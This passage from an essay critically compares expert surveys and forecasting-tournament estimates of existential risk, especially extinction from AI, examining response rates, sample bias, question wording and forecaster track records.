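They now learn the poll's result. If they think such a result is twice as likely in a dangerous century as in a safe one, the chance that they live in a dangerous century rises from 10% to about 18%, and their estimate of the risk rises to 3.7%. If they think a self-selected audience would have said 19% in either case, the poll gives them no reason to change their estimate, whatever it was, so it stays at 2.1%.

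One commenter on Part 13, calebp, complained that Thorstad calls Ord's estimates extremely high without justifying this or suggesting a different figure. Another reader pointed to the passage where Thorstad says that expert scepticism puts the burden of proof on Ord, and calebp agreed that the post was more reasonable than it had first seemed. Thorstad replied that Parts 9–11 give his reasons for doubting high levels of biological risk. His case for a low risk thus depends on those separate arguments, which concern biology and don't address the poll's figures for AI or nanotechnology.

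The burden of proof also matters to people who trust the poll only slightly. Someone who gives it 5% of the weight, and otherwise assumes no risk, still arrives at a risk of about 1% (0.05 × 19%). In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad criticises the similar argument that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". In his view, an initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before it deserves even a 1% probability. By that standard, a reader needs a better reason for the 5% weight than that it sounds modest.

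A critic of that post replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that Thorstad himself is too quick to treat some possibilities as negligible. Much of the dispute depends on these initial judgments. People who start from humanity's long record of survival see extinction by 2100 as an extraordinary claim. Others point out that for nearly all of that time nobody had nuclear weapons, engineered germs or advanced AI. They consider the record weak evidence about the next 74 years, and think a confident estimate of one in a million needs just as much support.

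### Thorstad's own use of the poll

Calling Thorstad inconsistent for citing a poll that fails his own tests would be a weak objection, because he only reports what the participants "estimated". An atheist can cite a survey of religious belief without endorsing the religion. But Thorstad leaves out the poll's limitations, which makes pessimism look like the settled opinion of a well-defined group.

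A reader of a shorter online version of the paper raised a better objection. Thorstad had defined existential risk pessimism as the view that the risk per century is very high, but the estimates he cited, including the poll's, covered only this century. Many pessimists expect the danger to fall if humanity gets through the next hundred years or so, an idea known as the time of perils. Thorstad agreed that his wording was a problem and that many pessimists hold this view. The poll has no estimates for the period after 2100, so it can't support his simplest model, in which the risk is the same in every century.

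### What "most experts" think

In Part 13, Thorstad writes that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. A commenter called ClimateDoc asked how he knew, pointing out that Part 10 of the series cites two papers by a total of seven authors and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had brought together. Another commenter, JWS, a self-described fan of Thorstad's work, found this disappointing in a blog that often accuses effective altruists of overconfidence.

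JWS also accused Thorstad of choosing his evidence selectively. Part 11 reports that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, cut their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% during the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to JWS, Part 11 omits that subject experts in the same tournament raised their estimate from 0.7% to 1%. JWS thought the gap between 1% and Ord's 3.3% was too small to count as deep scepticism.

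Thorstad called his claim "uncontroversial" and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to support it publicly. Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and had spent 13 years on a biotechnology advisory board in an EU country. He had already written that he could not see the biological risk coming close to 1% by 2100 unless people needlessly spread dangerous germs and the laboratories to handle them. His view adds one qualified sceptic to Thorstad's list, but it doesn't show what most experts think. Thorstad did not answer JWS's specific points in the thread.

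Better evidence might not have favoured Thorstad's critics. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* (2026), a forum post, examines three surveys and finds only the last well enough designed to support significant conclusions. The tournament's estimate of 1% came from 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, in a project that recruited through organisations concerned with existential risk. A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute invited 1,500 specialists, but only 46 completed it, perhaps because the organisers warned that it would take 5 to 15 hours. In the third survey, from 2026, 13 of the 25 people invited responded. They were seriously concerned about engineered germs but slightly more concerned about natural ones. The post takes this small survey as evidence that biosecurity experts have some concern about engineered germs,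 and calls for a much larger one.

Thorstad's claim about experts therefore has the same weakness as Bostrom's statement that estimates of 10–20% were "fairly typical" among people who had examined the issue. Both men generalise about a whole field from a few people who were not chosen to represent it.

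## Whether later surveys support the 2008 figures

Later surveys partly support the 2008 poll's figure for AI, but not its figure for extinction from any cause. The poll's median for extinction by superintelligent AI was 5%, and in 2023 more than a thousand AI researchers gave the same median in answer to a related question. The poll's median for extinction from any cause was 19%, but in a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave a median of 6% and superforecasters 1% in answer to almost the same question. For that figure, a defender can't argue that the poll's flaws hardly matter because larger and more careful surveys have since produced similar numbers.

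### AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. The group wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace and her co-authors count this as a 15% response rate.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction. 1,321 people estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Another 655 answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and their median was also 5%. The remaining 661 estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same outcomes, and their median was 10%.

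The question about losing control of AI drew the higher median, even though that is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity and so can't be more likely than all of them combined. The same gap had appeared in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, so it is probably not due to chance. Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to picture. If one phrase can double a median, an exact match between two differently worded surveys is partly luck.

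Critics objected to both the questions and the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also disliked the instruction to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. That instruction was part of a separate question about good and bad outcomes, not the three extinction questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues included no AI ethics conferences. Others were uneasy that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective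 altruism.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Much of the survey's funding went to paying participants, to attract people with no special interest in the subject.

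The bigger worry is that 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted never took part. About half of the participants put the risk at 5% or more, but they make up only 7.5% of everyone contacted, so in principle the other 92.5% could all think the risk is lower. Grace's best evidence against such an extreme skew is that the median was also 5% among participants who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People with so little interest in the topic are unlikely to have joined to warn about it.

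But the same finding makes the 5% less convincing as a measurement of risk. People who could remember at most a few conversations about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which suggests that a typical answer was based on little analysis. AI Impacts treats the forecasts as rough estimates. Grace argues they are still useful because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

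Two newer surveys offer evidence about attitudes. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Field infers that unfamiliarity lowers concern, but people who are already worried may read more about safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of researchers told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ,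 and someone who wants to slow down could assign almost any probability above zero to extinction.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Unlike the poll's participants, they wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money. The table's medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the comments beneath it, and the more detailed AI figures come from Hadshar and the institute. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is roughly the billion deaths used in the poll.

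| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | 2008 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | n/a |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 5% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Extinction from engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 2% |

The experts' 20% for catastrophe doesn't confirm the poll's 19% for extinction, because it includes disasters that most of humanity would survive. Their median for extinction was less than a third of the poll's. Their medians for individual risks were closer, at half the 2008 figures or slightly more. The superforecasters' estimates were lower than the poll's by a factor of 13 for AI and 200 for engineered pandemics. Every extinction median in the table is below its 2008 counterpart, even though the tournament defined extinction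 slightly more broadly.

The tournament has no response rate in the usual sense, because participants applied to join. Commenters on the announcement pointed to who applied and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to unconventional ideas.

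Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Few people know a lot about all three, so the pattern suggests that participants' general outlook affects their estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom feared this when they listed optimism and pessimism among the poll's biases.

### How much the audience matters

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question covered every cause, so the closest comparison in the 2008 poll is the overall figure of 19%, not the 5% for AI.

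The answers at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, so even the lowest was as high as the AI researchers' median, although the researchers were estimating the risk from AI alone. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, so the 25% figure would probably have been lower if the organisers had asked only about extinction.

A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views and had then given them essays on the subject. A defender of the survey replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays. As with the 2008 conference, nobody can now separate the effect of the material from that of who was invited.

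Answers collected at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026 allow a rough separation. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' plainest question but added the assumption that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

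The median estimate was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so these figures are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". The 20-point jump exaggerates the change, since a few people moving up one range can shift the median by that much. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did.

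Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean was already 34 points above the AI researchers' 16.2%, and the hour-long event added about six more. Part of the 34 points must come from the "unimpeded" assumption, the answer ranges and two years of AI progress, but people who choose to attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are not a random sample. If the 2008 conference was similar, the choice to attend distorted its poll more than the lectures did, although four days of talks could have had a larger effect than one hour.

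### What agreement between surveys is worth

The surveys asked for different things, even when their medians match.

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 poll | unknown | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI | none | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
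| Tournament experts, 2022 | 29 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard before the talk, 2026 | 89 | Extinction or disempowerment through unimpeded AI | none | 50% |

Only the tournament's questions come close to the 2008 wording. AI Impacts' 5% also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and its plainest question has no deadline. Someone who gives 5% to the two outcomes combined, and thinks them equally likely, gives extinction 2.5%, and some of that falls after 2100. Taken literally, then, the two 5% medians mean that AI researchers in 2023 thought extinction this century less likely than the conference participants had in 2008.

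The same difference makes it hard to compare the poll with higher estimates. A forum member commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results* wondered whether the 2008 participants thought extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI made up less than a quarter of all existential risk from AI, but found this unlikely given what researchers in the field tended to focus on at the time.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree have learned from the same sources. Suppose that four surveys have errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two surveys' errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are always identical. The average of the four is then only as reliable as the average of

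4 / (1 + 3r)

independent surveys. With r at 0 that is four, but with r at 0.8 it is about 1.2.

Nobody has measured r for these surveys, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016, had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes and became one of the most discussed papers of 2017. The 2023 invitation linked to earlier surveys, although Grace notes that the linked documents gave extinction little prominence. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement where estimates like the poll's circulate widely.

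People can also agree on a number without meaning much by it, and 5% is a natural choice for someone who wants to express "unlikely, but worth worrying about". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who saw examples of low-probability events expressed as odds gave answers almost a million times lower than those asked in another way. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, since they have firmer views or more practice with probabilities. This is plausible, but if asking in odds lowered experts' answers even a hundredfold, 5% would become 0.05%.

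### Whether good forecasters deserve more trust

Superforecasters are an alternative source if surveys of worried or unprepared people are unreliable, and their 1% estimate of total extinction risk is the lowest available from a large group. However, they earned their reputation on questions that mostly concern politics and economics and resolve within about two years. For questions about 2100, the organisers could only reward participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, but Hadshar and the institute caution that superforecasters are a small social group who may know each other's opinions.

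The tournament's participants underestimated how fast AI would progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of newer forecasts with what happened and found the same. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

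Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, however, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Todd's scores bear mainly on how soon advanced AI will arrive, not on how likely it is to kill everyone if it does, so forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI did not necessarily underestimate the danger by the same factor. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%. Even if they became certain that such AI would arrive by then, their median would still be a fifth of the poll's 5%, unless they also changed their minds about what the AI would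 do.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers were as wrong about the speed of progress as anyone, yet in AI Impacts' surveys of such researchers, the median risk of extinction or similar outcomes has never been below 5%. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the extinction medians stayed at 5% and 10%. At the 2026 summit, people who expected advanced AI sooner gave higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounted for about 6% of the variation.

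Forecasters also did better at predicting AI's consequences than its capabilities. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Extinction would be a consequence, so there is some reason to trust them more on it than their benchmark forecasts would suggest. But they may have been right about the economy and wrong about capabilities because they expect the near future to resemble the recent past, which works well until something unprecedented happens. If that expectation also explains the superforecasters' 0.38%, a higher figure is warranted, but Todd's scores don't show how much higher.
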